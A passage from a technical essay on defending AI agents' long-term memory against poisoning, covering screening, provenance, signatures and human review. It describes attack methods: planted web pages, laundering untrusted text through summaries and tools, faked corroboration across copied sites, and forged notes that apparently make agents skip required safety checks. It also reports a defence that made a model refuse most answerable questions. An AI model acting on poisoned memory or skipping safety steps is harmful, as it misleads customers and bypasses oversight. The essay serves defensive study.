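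0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

The product shipped with *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The planted exchanges had a lead of 0.32, which exceeded this margin, because their wording followed the questions. Accuracy was 0.317 with this defence and 0.300 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changing *w*ₜ to 0.35 and *w*ₛ to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 0.475, a little over half its original level.

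In that test, only the planted entries carried the untrusted label. Karunanidhi therefore added harmless untrusted material, so that about 94% of the untrusted entries were benign. The heavier trust weight still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, but no answer depended on the added material, so removing it also removed distractions. Karunanidhi then labelled the true evidence as untrusted and planted no entries. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without the defence to 0.042 with it. The defence kept the evidence from the model on all 120 questions, and the model declined to answer 96% of the time.

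That last case is extreme, but the refund company also relies on untrusted channels. Its agent learns about delays from couriers' web pages and about broken lamps from customers' emails. If a tenth of the evidence it needs arrives that way, Karunanidhi's reasoning implies that it will fail to answer about a tenth of the questions it could have answered. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota, which would limit untrusted entries to a share of the retrieved text but always leave them some room. Nobody has tested the quota yet, and it would also depend on correct origin labels.

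For single entries, the other evidence favors screening at writing over screening at retrieval. In Gao and colleagues' results, the judge and the consistency check at writing reduced overall corruption from 62.6% to 17.8% and 20.1%, respectively, while ranking by source reliability at retrieval left it at 52.4%. Bhowmik's filter at retrieval raised false alarms more than five times as often as the one at writing. It received only a short extracted memory, without the question or the original conversation, and could repeat the same wrong decision each time that memory was retrieved. Bhowmik cautions that the two filters also had different prompts, so the stage may not explain the whole difference.

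Screening at retrieval works better than screening at writing when the harm depends on a combination of entries. Ranking by source reliability was the best single defence against compositional attacks, at 17.0%, because it acts when the entries would be combined. A check at retrieval can also make up for a failed check at writing, as it did for Llama in the tests by Torres and colleagues. Such a check leaves the entry in the store, whereas a refusal at writing determines what the agent will know later, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out.

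The best overall result in Gao and colleagues' comparison, 10.7%, came from combining checks at writing with checks at retrieval. A scheme with human reviewers has to put checks at writing first, though, because a person can't monitor every chat in which the agent might retrieve an entry. Checks at retrieval are better suited to limiting the damage from entries that got through.

### What a screen can settle

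Software can refuse a write that contains a card number, a password, or an instruction for the model to disregard its instructions. Wrongly refusing a write usually loses only one note. Writes that withdraw a permission are again the exception, and refusing one should alert someone immediately.

Software can also check a claim against a record outside the agent's control. If a note gives an order's delivery date, for example, software can compare it with the date in the order database. The result is reliable because it depends on the record rather than on a judgment of the note's text.

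Other notes that the screen doesn't flag can take effect without human review if little depends on them. For example, a note that a customer prefers email could pass the screen and still be false, but the company can tolerate a few such errors.

Writes in the two reviewed tiers still go to a person even when screening finds no problem, and so should any entry that conflicts with an approved one. The 90-day note could pass the pattern rules, the classifier and the perplexity filter. If the contradiction check flags a conflict with the 30-day rule, the software can show the head of refunds both entries together, but the note should go to her even if the check finds nothing.

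## Checking where an entry came from and what supports it

Content screening alone can't show whether the 90-day note is true, but the note's history can help. A rule the agent copied from the company's written policy is probably right, while one it found on a stranger's web page needs more checking. Even when the history is complete, the agent may have accurately copied a source that was wrong, so the refund company also has to check whether anything reliable supports the entry.

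### What a provenance record holds

Suppose someone plants a web page with the false claim that the company's spring-sale refunds are automatic for 90 days. A customer sends the agent a link to the page, and the agent reads it and saves the claim as a note at the end of the chat. The note's provenance record should have four parts.

| Part | For the spring-sale note |
|---|---|
| Channel | A public web page, reached through a link from a customer |
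| Author | The support agent wrote the note; the page's author is unknown |
| Source text | A saved copy of the page as the agent saw it |
| Transformations | The agent summarised the chat, then reworded the summary as a rule |

The channel matters because the agent writes almost everything in its memory, so a record that named only the author would attribute the false rule to a trusted company system. The company needs its own copy of the page because whoever planted the page can change or delete it later. The list of transformations shows where the meaning changed. Here the page described refunds as "automatic", and the agent reworded that as a rule that no supervisor needs to be involved.

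The agent shouldn't record an entry's origin itself, since the page it read could influence what it enters. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a design in which software outside the model sets the origin based on the channel through which the text arrived and ignores the text itself. A web page headed "official refund policy" is still labelled as a web page.

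*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that follows the rule "evidence before belief". The software first stores each user message in a row that it never rewrites and picks out exact values such as dates, amounts and web addresses. A language model then proposes facts to remember. Each proposed fact must share enough wording with the stored message, repeat any exact values correctly, concern someone or something named there, and preserve any negation or doubt. A fact that passes keeps a link to its source, so that someone can later inspect, correct or delete it.

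In an audit of this process, 67.4% of the proposed facts contained no hard anchor, so the strictest of the four checks had nothing to compare. The other checks still applied, and the software rejected 11 of the 132 proposed facts in total, mostly because they shared too little wording with the source or contained invented values. The number of rejections doesn't show how many accepted facts were wrong.

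At the refund company, such checks would easily catch an agent that misread 30 days as 90. They would have more trouble with the claim about the supervisor, which contains no number. They would accept the 90-day period from the planted page, because the entry matches its source. Joshi acknowledges that provenance can show that a source supports a fact, but not that the fact is true.

### What a signature proves

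An attacker who can edit the database could change the provenance record along with the note. A signature makes such edits detectable. In the version that Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, describes, a server holds a secret key *K* and computes a tag for each entry when the agent saves it,

tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time),

where ‖ joins pieces of text together. HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a key into a number, in this case one of 256 bits. The server can recompute the number at any time, but someone without the key has no realistic chance of guessing it. When the agent later retrieves an entry, the software recomputes the tag and discards the entry if the tags differ. If an intruder changed "30 days" to "90 days" in the database, the tag would no longer match. Sharma's tag covers only the content, session and time, so a company that also wants to protect the channel and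 source text has to include them in what it signs.

Sharma tested the tag on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, such as how large an expense can be before the finance chief has to approve it. Some tests assumed an attacker who could write to the database but couldn't use the signing service. Without a defence, the agent gave the attacker's answer to 14 or 15 of the 15 questions, and a filter for suspicious text reduced this to 13 at best. With the tag, the attack never worked. Other tests assumed an attacker who was an ordinary user, whose entries the agent saved and signed as usual, and this attack worked on 14 or 15 questions even with the tag.

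Most people with a motive to attack the refund company are in the same position as that ordinary user, and the agent itself will sign their false notes.

To limit such attacks, Sharma adds random sampling. The software retrieves the 20 best-matching entries, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. One bad entry among 20 has a 25% chance of appearing in any one draw. It has to appear in at least three of the five draws to win a majority, so its chance of success is at most

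10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials. In another test, the agent itself wrote and signed the false entry during ordinary conversation, and sampling reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The protection weakens quickly if the attacker gets more entries saved. With three bad entries among 20, the bound rises to 68.4%, and with three among 13, Sharma measured a success rate of 92.7%. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one. The judge has to recognise a malicious answer, which is hard if it hasn't been given the company's real refund period.

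Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, argue that signatures and anomaly checks can both miss forged entries if an attacker takes over a component that already has permission to write to memory, such as a plugin. The forged entries carry valid signatures, and the attacker can word them like the agent's genuine notes. They tested this with forged notes that described a required safety check as already done. Agents running on the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini skipped the check in 99% to 100% of trials, even when the software accepted only signed notes.

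An anomaly detector, which dropped notes that looked unlike the agent's usual ones, did only a little better. The attack succeeded 78% of the time with blunt forgeries and 85% with reworded ones. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286 for familiarity, and reworded forgeries scored between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could separate them. This detector only compared words, and a more sophisticated one might catch more forgeries.

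Rahman and Kim propose checking whether a safety step actually happened instead of trusting the note. Whenever trusted code carries out a safety step, it adds an event to a separate log. Each event has a tag computed from its contents and the previous event's tag, so altering an event breaks the chain. If the agent tries to skip a step because its memory lists the step as done, the software looks for a matching event for the same person or item and carries out the step if it finds none. In three simulated tasks on three models, no forged note caused a step to be skipped, and the software never blocked a skip that the log supported.

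The refund company could use such a log to check a note that a supervisor has already approved a $260 refund, because the log would show whether the payment system recorded an approval for that order. The log protects only the decisions that the company connects to it, and a past event remains valid until someone sets an expiry date. The log can't confirm the 90-day rule, because that is a policy and not a step that software carried out.

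### How an entry loses its untrusted origin

A company that records every channel can still lose track of the planted page, because the agent and its tools keep producing new text from old text. Louck describes three ways this hides where the text came from.

One is the agent's own summary. The agent reads the planted page, includes the refund rule in its summary of the chat, and later turns the summary into a note. If the software labels each text by its immediate author, it marks the page as external but the summary and the note as the agent's work. Anyone who checks the note finds a sentence in the agent's usual style with no link to the page.

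Outside text can also pass through a tool the company trusts, which Louck calls a trusted-tool echo. For example, the agent might send the planted page to the company's own translation tool and save the result. The saved text then appears to come from an internal system, although the tool only translated it.

The remaining route is for an attacker to fake agreement between sources. The attacker puts the 90-day rule on a web page, in a product review and in an email to the support desk, and the agent saves a note from each. Software that trusts a claim once several entries agree will then trust this one. An attacker has to set up this agreement deliberately, whereas agents summarise text and pass it to tools as part of their normal work.

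### Binding the origin at the time of writing

Louck ranks entries as untrusted, agent-written or trusted, in rising order, and treats a defence as a function *D* that assigns one of these levels to each entry. A defence is malleable if some laundering step *τ* can raise the level of an entry *x* without anyone trustworthy vouching for it,

D(τ(x)) > D(x).

Rewording a text changes how a classifier processes it and can also break the link between a note and its source. Rewording can therefore undermine defences that rely on the classifier or the link.

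Louck used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps, on a small formal model of an agent's memory. It gave three results:

- If the agent's permission to act on an entry depends on the entry's text or on a link that rewording can break, an attack exists. The checker found one with three steps: save the outside text, paraphrase it, act on it.
- If the software doesn't fix an entry's origin when the agent writes it, an attack also exists.
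- If the software does fix the origin, and trust can rise only when at least two independent trusted parties support the entry or the user freshly authorises the action, no attack succeeds in any of the 3,270 states that the model can reach.

Checking an entry's origin works only if the origin label stays with the text. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted page, and the output of any tool that received untrusted input, must remain untrusted. Like Biba's low-water mark policy, this prevents a claim from gaining trust through repetition. For example, a refund rule planted on an external page would keep its external label when the agent summarizes it, translates it and writes it into a final note.

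The software therefore needs to know what the agent had read before writing an entry. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, points out that a log of tool calls records an agent's memory retrievals only if the agent makes them through a tool. With an agent such as HERMES, which loads its notes automatically, the company would also have to log what the agent loads.

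Louck compared this design with four alternatives on eight models. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| What the defence relies on | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| How trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Recorded links from notes to sources | 0% | 47% |
| Controls within one session, with memory assumed clean | 84% | 68% |
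| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from the design, because in this test the software always gave each entry the right origin. The high figures after laundering are more informative because they show how little the other defences help once someone has reworded or repeated the text. When Louck removed the rule that lets corroboration raise trust, attacks still failed, but the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77% because they could no longer act on outside information that trusted sources confirmed.

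The guarantee assumes that the company authenticates its channels, so that nobody can pass off a web page as the output of an internal tool. It also assumes that the attacker does not control how users authorise actions and that the parties who support an entry are independent. The full check covers a model with three memory slots and two sessions, and Louck extends it to larger systems with an argument that is only partly machine-checked. The design protects only actions, so the agent could still tell a customer that she has 90 days.

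Some of these assumptions don't fit the refund company. Louck counts the user as trusted, but most of the agent's users are customers, and a customer who wants a late refund shouldn't be able to authorise it. Tools that store outside text are also a problem. A customer may have typed the 90-day claim into an order's comment field last month. If a trusted employee asks the agent to look up that order, every input to the tool is trusted, so the comment will count as trusted too unless the company labels that field separately.

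### When the source itself is false

An entry can be false even when its signatures and origin labels are all correct. In evidence injection, for example, checking the citation only leads back to the attacker's page.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied this with agents that look for security flaws in software and can search 8,651 write-ups by security researchers. For each task, they added a write-up with a false claim designed to mislead the agent, such as that a real flaw can't be exploited. Each added write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The most effective ones described the author's own attempts, included invented measurements, and acknowledged the right approach before explaining why it supposedly fails.

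Whether an agent adopted a false claim depended mainly on what evidence the agent had against it. Park and colleagues distinguish three levels of such evidence. The refund examples are illustrations.

| What could refute the claim | False claim at the refund company | How the security agents treated such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can inspect | This order came to $150, when the order record shows $240 | They rejected nearly all of them |
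| Knowledge the model has from training | Ordinary glass doesn't break when dropped | Newer models rejected some that older ones adopted |
| The behaviour of a running system | The payment system accepts spring-sale refunds until day 90 | They adopted nearly all of them |

Models adopted most of the false claims at the third level when no correct write-up was available. In hacking exercises, Claude adopted all five of the false claims it received, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted all nine of theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-known flaws in real software, but it adopted false claims about seven of eight flaws published after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth claim, about the database Redis, because it knew enough about Redis to see the error, although an earlier Claude model had adopted the same claim.

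The levels fit these results so neatly partly because Park and colleagues considered the agents' behaviour when assigning the levels. With only 11 exercises and 11 real flaws, the exact percentages also matter less than the pattern. The explanation is still plausible, because an agent can't refute a claim without access to evidence against it. In one exercise, all three model families adopted a false claim when no other write-up was available, but in a test with normal tool access, an agent rejected the claim after finding program code that contradicted it.

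Two simple defences helped in some cases. Park and colleagues instructed the agents to separate the claims they could verify from those they couldn't. On five exercises with claims about running systems, this cut adoption from 100% to about zero. However, the agents could rely on the program's source code instead, and the instruction doesn't supply evidence when none exists. Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption substantially when correct write-ups were available, but it didn't help when all the sources were false or uninformative. Park and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, for instance by publishing many matching pages or imitating an official notice. They recommend that an agent look for more evidence or defer to a person when its plan depends mainly on a claim it can't verify.

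The agent can partly refute the 90-day rule from the files, because the written policy gives 30 days. But the planted page could present the spring sale as an exception that the company hasn't yet added to the policy. No file rules that out, so the agent would have to test the payment system or ask someone who knows the terms of the sale.

### Three pages that count as one

Suppose the agent looks for evidence of the 90-day rule and finds it on a deals blog, a coupon site and a shopping forum. The blog links to the planted page, the coupon site repeats a misspelling from that page, and the forum post quotes the coupon site. All three got the rule from the planted page, so they count as one source.

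An example with invented numbers shows how much the independence of sources matters. Suppose the rule has a 5% chance of being true before any search (odds of 1 to 19), and a page stating it is four times as likely to appear if the rule is true as if it is false. One such page raises the odds to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. Three independent pages would multiply the original odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, raising the probability to about 77%. Three copies of the same page would leave it at 17%, unless the people who copied the page checked it first.

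Even the factor of four is too high. Someone who wants a late refund will publish the page whether or not the rule is true, so the page is no evidence for the rule.

Louck counts two parties as independent only if they have distinct identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't get their information from a common source. Louck tested what happens when a claim needs support from two trusted parties and an attacker takes over some of them. If the attacker controlled two that shared a domain, simple counting let the attack succeed in 67% of runs, while a check for shared domains stopped it every time. If the two were independent, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs with either method, and requiring support from three parties stopped it. Louck suggests requiring two parties for routine, reversible actions and more for large payments or changes to permissions.

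By this standard, the three websites provide no support because none of them is a trusted party. The sale terms in the marketing department's files and the refund limit in the payment system could count as two sources of support if nobody copied one from the other.

Software can look for signs of copying, such as links, dates and shared errors, but a language model can reword a page so thoroughly that none remain. Asking how a source would know the claim is often more useful. The marketing manager who set the terms of the sale knows the refund period directly, while a coupon site must have got it from somewhere else. If the software can't trace where two outside sources got a claim, it should count them as one source.

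### Corroborating an entry before it reaches a reviewer

The refund company can run the following procedure while an entry waits in staging. It combines ideas from the work above, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Complete the record. The software saves the channel, author, source text and transformations, signs them together with the entry, and gives the entry the label of the least trusted material the agent had read. If part of the record is missing, it treats the entry as untrusted.
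2. Split the entry into separate claims. The false spring-sale note contains two, that the refund period is 90 days and that no supervisor needs to be involved.
3. Compare each claim with the saved source text. The 90 days match the planted page. The supervisor claim goes further than the page's word "automatic", so the software marks it as possibly the agent's own addition.
4. Decide what could refute each claim. This may be a record that the company controls, general knowledge, a test of a running system, or a person who knows the answer.
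5. Search for evidence on both sides, starting with records that neither the agent nor a customer can edit. The software should choose its own searches and not follow links from the original source, because whoever planted the page may have planted the linked pages too.
6. Trace each supporting source to its origin. Sources with a common origin count once, and anything copied from the entry itself, such as a promoted knowledge-base article, doesn't count.
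7. Attach the results to the entry, with the relevant passages for and against each claim.

For the spring-sale note, the results would show that the written policy and the payment system both give 30 days, and that the note's only support is one untrusted page and three copies of it. The note stays in tier 4. Even good support shouldn't move an entry to a lower tier, since an attacker may have planted the support too.

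Some entries, such as the note about the slow courier, can go through the procedure without human review if the company's own records settle them. Other entries will have too few independent sources, and Louck's design then requires a person to confirm the action. Louck leaves open how often routine decisions have two independent trusted sources, so a company should measure this on its own entries before estimating the reviewers' workload.

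When a search finds nothing for or against a claim, the software should mark the claim as unsupported instead of leaving the field empty, because a reviewer could easily mistake an empty field for a sign that the claim passed the check.

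## How well human reviewers catch bad entries

Before the false spring-sale note reaches the head of refunds, software traces it to a web page and attaches any evidence it can find. She then has to decide whether to accept the note. The scheme relies on reviewers like her to stop the most harmful entries, but few studies have measured how often people get such decisions right, and most of the results are discouraging.

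### An audit of 480 entries

The most direct measurement comes from Zou and colleagues, who asked people to judge 240 entries that the MemHarm attack had written to agents' memories and 240 matching genuine entries. The reviewers came from Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. They had to be adults with fluent English and a good record on the site, but they didn't have to know anything about the agents' work.

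Each reviewer saw an entry with some context from its source, a description of the agent's role and a neutral policy on what the agent should remember. No reviewer saw both the attacked and the genuine version of the same entry, or what the agent later did with it. Reviewers rated from 1 to 5 whether they would keep the entry as a normal, properly authorised memory without passing it on for further review. A rating of 4 or 5 meant keeping it. Reviewers were asked to consider whether an entry seemed to introduce an unauthorised rule, but they weren't asked to look for attacks.

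At least three people rated each entry, and the median rating decided whether it was kept. These panels rejected 19.6% of the attacked entries and 11.3% of the genuine ones. Given the sample sizes, the true gap between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 15 percentage points.

The reviewers rated the entries fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so careless clicking doesn't explain the result. Most of the attacked entries looked normal to them.

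Panels did much better against four older attacks, including AgentPoison and MINJA. They kept only 2% to 25% of the entries from these attacks, depending on the attack, the agent's model and the test. The older attacks tend to leave commands, trigger phrases or odd reasoning in memory, which software can often detect too. So people who read an entry without checking it against other sources seem to miss much the same kinds of entries as automatic screens do.

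### What an approval is worth at these rates

Suppose the refund company receives 10,000 proposed writes, of which 1% are poisoned, and its reviewers perform exactly like the panels.

| Review | Poisoned entries accepted | Good entries accepted | Poisoned share of accepted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |
| One approval | 80 | 8,781 | 0.91% |
| Two independent approvals | 65 | 7,789 | 0.82% |

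Requiring two approvals rejects about 21% of the company's good entries and still lets through almost two thirds of the poisoned ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that an accepted entry is poisoned by about 0.91 (0.804/0.887). It would take seven independent approvals to halve those odds, and they would reject 57% of the good entries.

Real approvals are also unlikely to be independent. Since the reviewers in the audit largely agreed with one another, a second person looking at the same screen would often repeat the first one's judgement. The company would then lose fewer good entries and catch fewer bad ones than the table suggests.

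These rates also raise the break-even harm. In the earlier example, with one bad write in 200 and a $2 review, it was about $900 for a reviewer who caught half of the bad writes. With the audit's rates, the condition becomes

0.005 × 0.196 × *H* > 2 + 0.995 × 0.113 × 5,

so *H* has to exceed about $2,600. That is 44 wrong refunds of $60 each, compared with 15 before. Even this is generous, because the rates come from panels of at least three people. If three reviews cost $6, the break-even harm is about $6,700, or 112 wrong refunds.

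The false 90-day rule might do that much damage in a busy season, but the note about a promised $40 refund, which is also in the one-reviewer tier, never could. The company would do better to have software compare the amount in that note with the saved chat.

### Reviewers who know the subject

The head of refunds should catch far more than one false refund rule in five, because she knows the refund period and can open the written policy. The people in the audit were more like a stranger, who would have no reason to object to an entry saying that spring-sale orders qualify for a refund for 90 days. The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody appears to have repeated the audit with reviewers like her.

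*When Not to Write Memory* (2026) studied an automatic method for deciding which agent findings should become lasting memories. People reviewed 133 candidates with potentially serious effects and overturned so many of the automatic approvals that the method could safely accept effectively none on its own. The candidates had passed surface checks and had repeated support in the agents' records, but that support was weaker than it looked.

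This suggests that people who examine the evidence can be much stricter than software. It can't show how often the reviewers are right, because their verdicts served as the correct answers. A reviewer who rejected everything would also overturn every automatic approval.

Biology has a longer record of expert review. Protein databases list protein sequences with labels describing what each protein does. In most of them, software assigns the labels, usually by copying from a similar protein, but in Swiss-Prot human curators review them. In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked 7,255 entries from Swiss-Prot and three largely automatic databases. They chose 37 well-studied enzyme families and tested whether each sequence had the features its labelled function requires.

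In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, average error rates across six broader groups of enzymes ranged from about 5% to 63%. In one of those databases, almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 had a wrong label, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. Schnoes and colleagues think software spread many of these errors by copying labels that were already wrong, much as an agent can base new notes on a false one.

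Some of this difference comes from Swiss-Prot containing a disproportionate number of well-studied proteins, which are easier to label correctly, rather than from reviewers catching errors. In one group of enzymes, Swiss-Prot's error rate was 4%, compared with 3% to 8% in the other databases, so review made no clear difference there. A few families had quite high error rates even in Swiss-Prot.

The data are also old, as *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* points out, and cover only families that scientists had already studied closely. That later paper reports laboratory tests of 122 sequences from a single enzyme class and infers that at least 78% of the sequences in the class may be mislabeled. It doesn't compare reviewed with unreviewed databases, but its results suggest that mislabeling continued after 2005.

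In the database that Schnoes and colleagues examined most closely, 85% of the wrong labels were more specific than the evidence supported. For example, a protein might clearly belong to a broad group, but software would give it the exact function of one member. Agents also go beyond the evidence when they turn one late refund into a general rule. Reviewers should therefore be able to edit an entry so that it claims only what the evidence supports, as well as approve or reject it.

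Expert checking against independent evidence should work for agents' writes too. But Swiss-Prot's curators mostly deal with honest mistakes, while an attacker chooses errors that a reviewer is likely to miss. Experts and their sources can also share a false belief. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* notes that errors in the underlying science are much harder to find than many of the errors automated checks can detect. For decades, until 2001, biologists accepted a mistaken account of how the enzyme lysozyme works. If someone had changed the refund company's written policy, the head of refunds could carefully check a false note against it and still approve the note.

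### Edits held back on Wikipedia

Wikipedia, where volunteers review edits, provides evidence on a much larger scale. Some language editions use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds edits from people with new accounts or no account until a trusted editor accepts them. Until then, readers see the last accepted version. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 editions over the 12 months before and after each one introduced FlaggedRevs.

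The study measured how many edits each month were visible to readers and later undone by an editor. This number fell by 1.78 standard deviations among people without accounts and by 1.27 among all editors together. One standard deviation is a typical month-to-month variation within an edition. The number showed no clear change among returning registered users, many of whom skip the review.

This is strong evidence that holding edits back protects readers, but much weaker evidence of how accurate reviewers are. If a reviewer accepted a false sentence and nobody noticed the error, the study counted it as a good edit. Wikipedia reviewers also look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes, and the false refund rule looks like neither.

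Review didn't noticeably improve what people submitted. Editors still undid about the same share of edits, so reviewers still had plenty of bad edits to reject. One possible reason is that FlaggedRevs doesn't notify people when a reviewer accepts or rejects their edit. A support agent won't learn from a rejection either unless the company's software sends it the reviewer's decision.

The share of newcomers who returned fell only slightly, although the people who ran these editions had worried that waiting would drive them away. The refund company can ignore this risk because an agent can't lose interest. The delay itself still matters, though. The median for edits by people without accounts was two hours on German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia.

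Exempting agents from review based on their past edits, as Wikipedia does with its editors, would be a mistake. On German Wikipedia, an account's edits skip review after it has made at least 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. A support agent could save 300 good notes within a few weeks and then read a page planted by an attacker, and the notes it saved from that page would skip review. Wikipedia can also rely on the public to find some of the errors that reviewers accept, while an agent's private memory may have no reader except the agent.

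### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people confirm one request after another. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when the person isn't tired. Either can lead a reviewer to approve a bad entry without noticing the problem.

Coding agents provide the best data, because many of them ask a developer for approval before they run a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 used such approvals as of April 2026. A single coding task can trigger dozens of requests.

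Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Measuring attention requires inserting requests that a careful person would refuse.

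Anthropic measured how often 1,053 paid professional testers caught a dangerous command while working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

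Fatigue can explain why the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't easily explain why more than four fifths of testers missed the command early in a session. Automation bias may be part of the reason, but the experiment can't isolate it because no comparison group reviewed the same commands from a human colleague. The testers also had little to lose in an artificial environment, so developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic published the results to justify switching its users to automatic approval, so it has an interest in unflattering figures for manual review.

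Even so, these catch rates are low enough to affect whether review is worth its cost for the refund company. If a reviewer catches 17% of bad writes and never rejects a good one, a $2 review pays for itself once a bad write does about $2,400 of harm. If the reviewer catches only 5%, a bad write has to do $8,000 of harm before the review pays for itself. The same person's approval can therefore be worth much less at the end of a long session than at the start.

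Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Human reviewers stopped only six that it had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. These results may not justify leaving reviews of memory entries to software, because the text of a dangerous command often reveals the danger, unlike the text of the 90-day note.

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because they know things about their intentions that no model can work out from a prompt. For a refund rule, the argument is convincing if the reviewer has that knowledge. For a dangerous command, that knowledge matters less, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that software often does the review better. The head of refunds should therefore spend her time on claims that she can settle and software can't.

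How the software presents decisions may matter too. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. This suggests that people pay attention when a decision is infrequent and its purpose is clear. It doesn't show that they find dangers in plans, because many of the rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach.

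The refund company could group related entries into one decision for the same reason. If an attacker splits the spring-sale rule into three harmless-looking notes, a reviewer who sees them together is more likely to notice what they imply.

Shortcuts can undo the benefits of human review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Wang and colleagues point out that such choices keep expanding an agent's permissions, and nothing reduces them again. A memory review screen shouldn't have a button that approves everything from the same agent or source.

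### What the reviewer should see

The refund company can build its review screen around five elements. The figures for affected orders are invented.

| Element | What the screen shows for the spring-sale note |
|---|---|
| Diff (the changes from the approved text) | The refund period changes from 30 to 90 days for spring-sale orders, and the supervisor's approval disappears |
| Original source | The relevant passage from the saved web page, marked as a public page that a customer linked to |
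| Conflicting entries | The written policy and the payment system's setting, which both give 30 days |
| Who will read the entry | The support agent in every customer chat, with 1,200 spring-sale orders that the rule could affect |
| Required reason | A field where the reviewer names the record or person that settles the refund period |

No published study appears to have tested how much each element improves memory review. The evidence for these elements is indirect, and some of it is limited.

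There is good indirect evidence for showing reviewers a diff. In the audit by Zou and colleagues, reviewers never saw an attacked entry beside its genuine version, and they missed most of the changes. A diff would have shown them which detail to check, though not which version was true. Wikipedia keeps the text before and after every edit so that anyone can inspect or reverse a change.

A new note has no earlier version, so the software should compare it with the closest approved entry on the same subject. For a deletion, the screen should show the full text that will disappear and what the agent will do without it. A reviewer might easily approve removing an "old note" about refunds without realising it contains the $200 limit.

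Some of the protein databases gave proteins a label copied without a reference to its original source, where it described a broad group with many functions. As Schnoes and colleagues explain, the label then appeared to describe a single enzyme that carries out two reactions, although no such enzyme exists in that group. A reviewer who could see where the label came from would have had a chance to spot the mistake.

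Human reviewers should see the source before any argument the agent makes for its entry, and perhaps shouldn't see that argument at all. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool output from its automatic reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it could read them. That reviewer is a language model, but a confident explanation could well mislead a tired person too.

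A memory reviewer has to see the source to judge whether it supports the entry. Hidden instructions won't hijack a person as they can a model, but a well-written false page can still persuade her. The review screen should therefore show the planted page next to the company's own policy and clearly mark which one an outsider could have written.

Showing conflicting entries together might have prevented one of Swiss-Prot's own mistakes. The database listed a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I, even though published experiments had found that the protein was a different enzyme and that another soybean gene produced the real glyoxalase I. A screen that showed both candidates would have given a curator a specific question to answer. Seeing two refund periods for the same sale would do the same for a reviewer.

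The evidence for showing reviewers who will read an entry is the weakest, because it comes from one engineer's habit. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, he says he lets the automatic check approve all his coding work but goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams. The better argument is that a reviewer can't estimate the harm from a false entry without knowing how many orders it could affect. The number should come from the order database, since the agent may underestimate it.

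Requiring reviewers to give a reason is useful only if the reason is hard to give without checking the entry. If they can type anything, they will soon have entered "looks fine" hundreds of times. Schnoes and colleagues recommend a fixed set of codes for the kind of evidence behind each protein label. In their own analysis, they had to ignore words such as "predicted" and "likely" because the databases didn't define them precisely. The refund company could offer a short list of reasons, such as "matches the written policy" or "confirmed by the person who set the terms", and require a link or a name with each choice. Software can check that the link leads to a record the agent didn't write.

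For the most important entries, the software could also have the reviewer enter a fact, such as a refund period, before it shows her the agent's version. If she types 30 and the agent wrote 90, she will notice the conflict even if she would otherwise have skimmed past it. This is untested and would take too much time for routine notes.

### Whether review becomes a ceremony

A sceptic could accept all five elements and still expect the reviewer to approve entries without checking them, leaving the company with a signature to show an auditor but no real protection. A review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), gives this view some support. It found that human oversight is often listed as a safeguard without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use or what authority they have to overrule the system. Most of the proposed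 mechanisms were supported by arguments but not by measurements.

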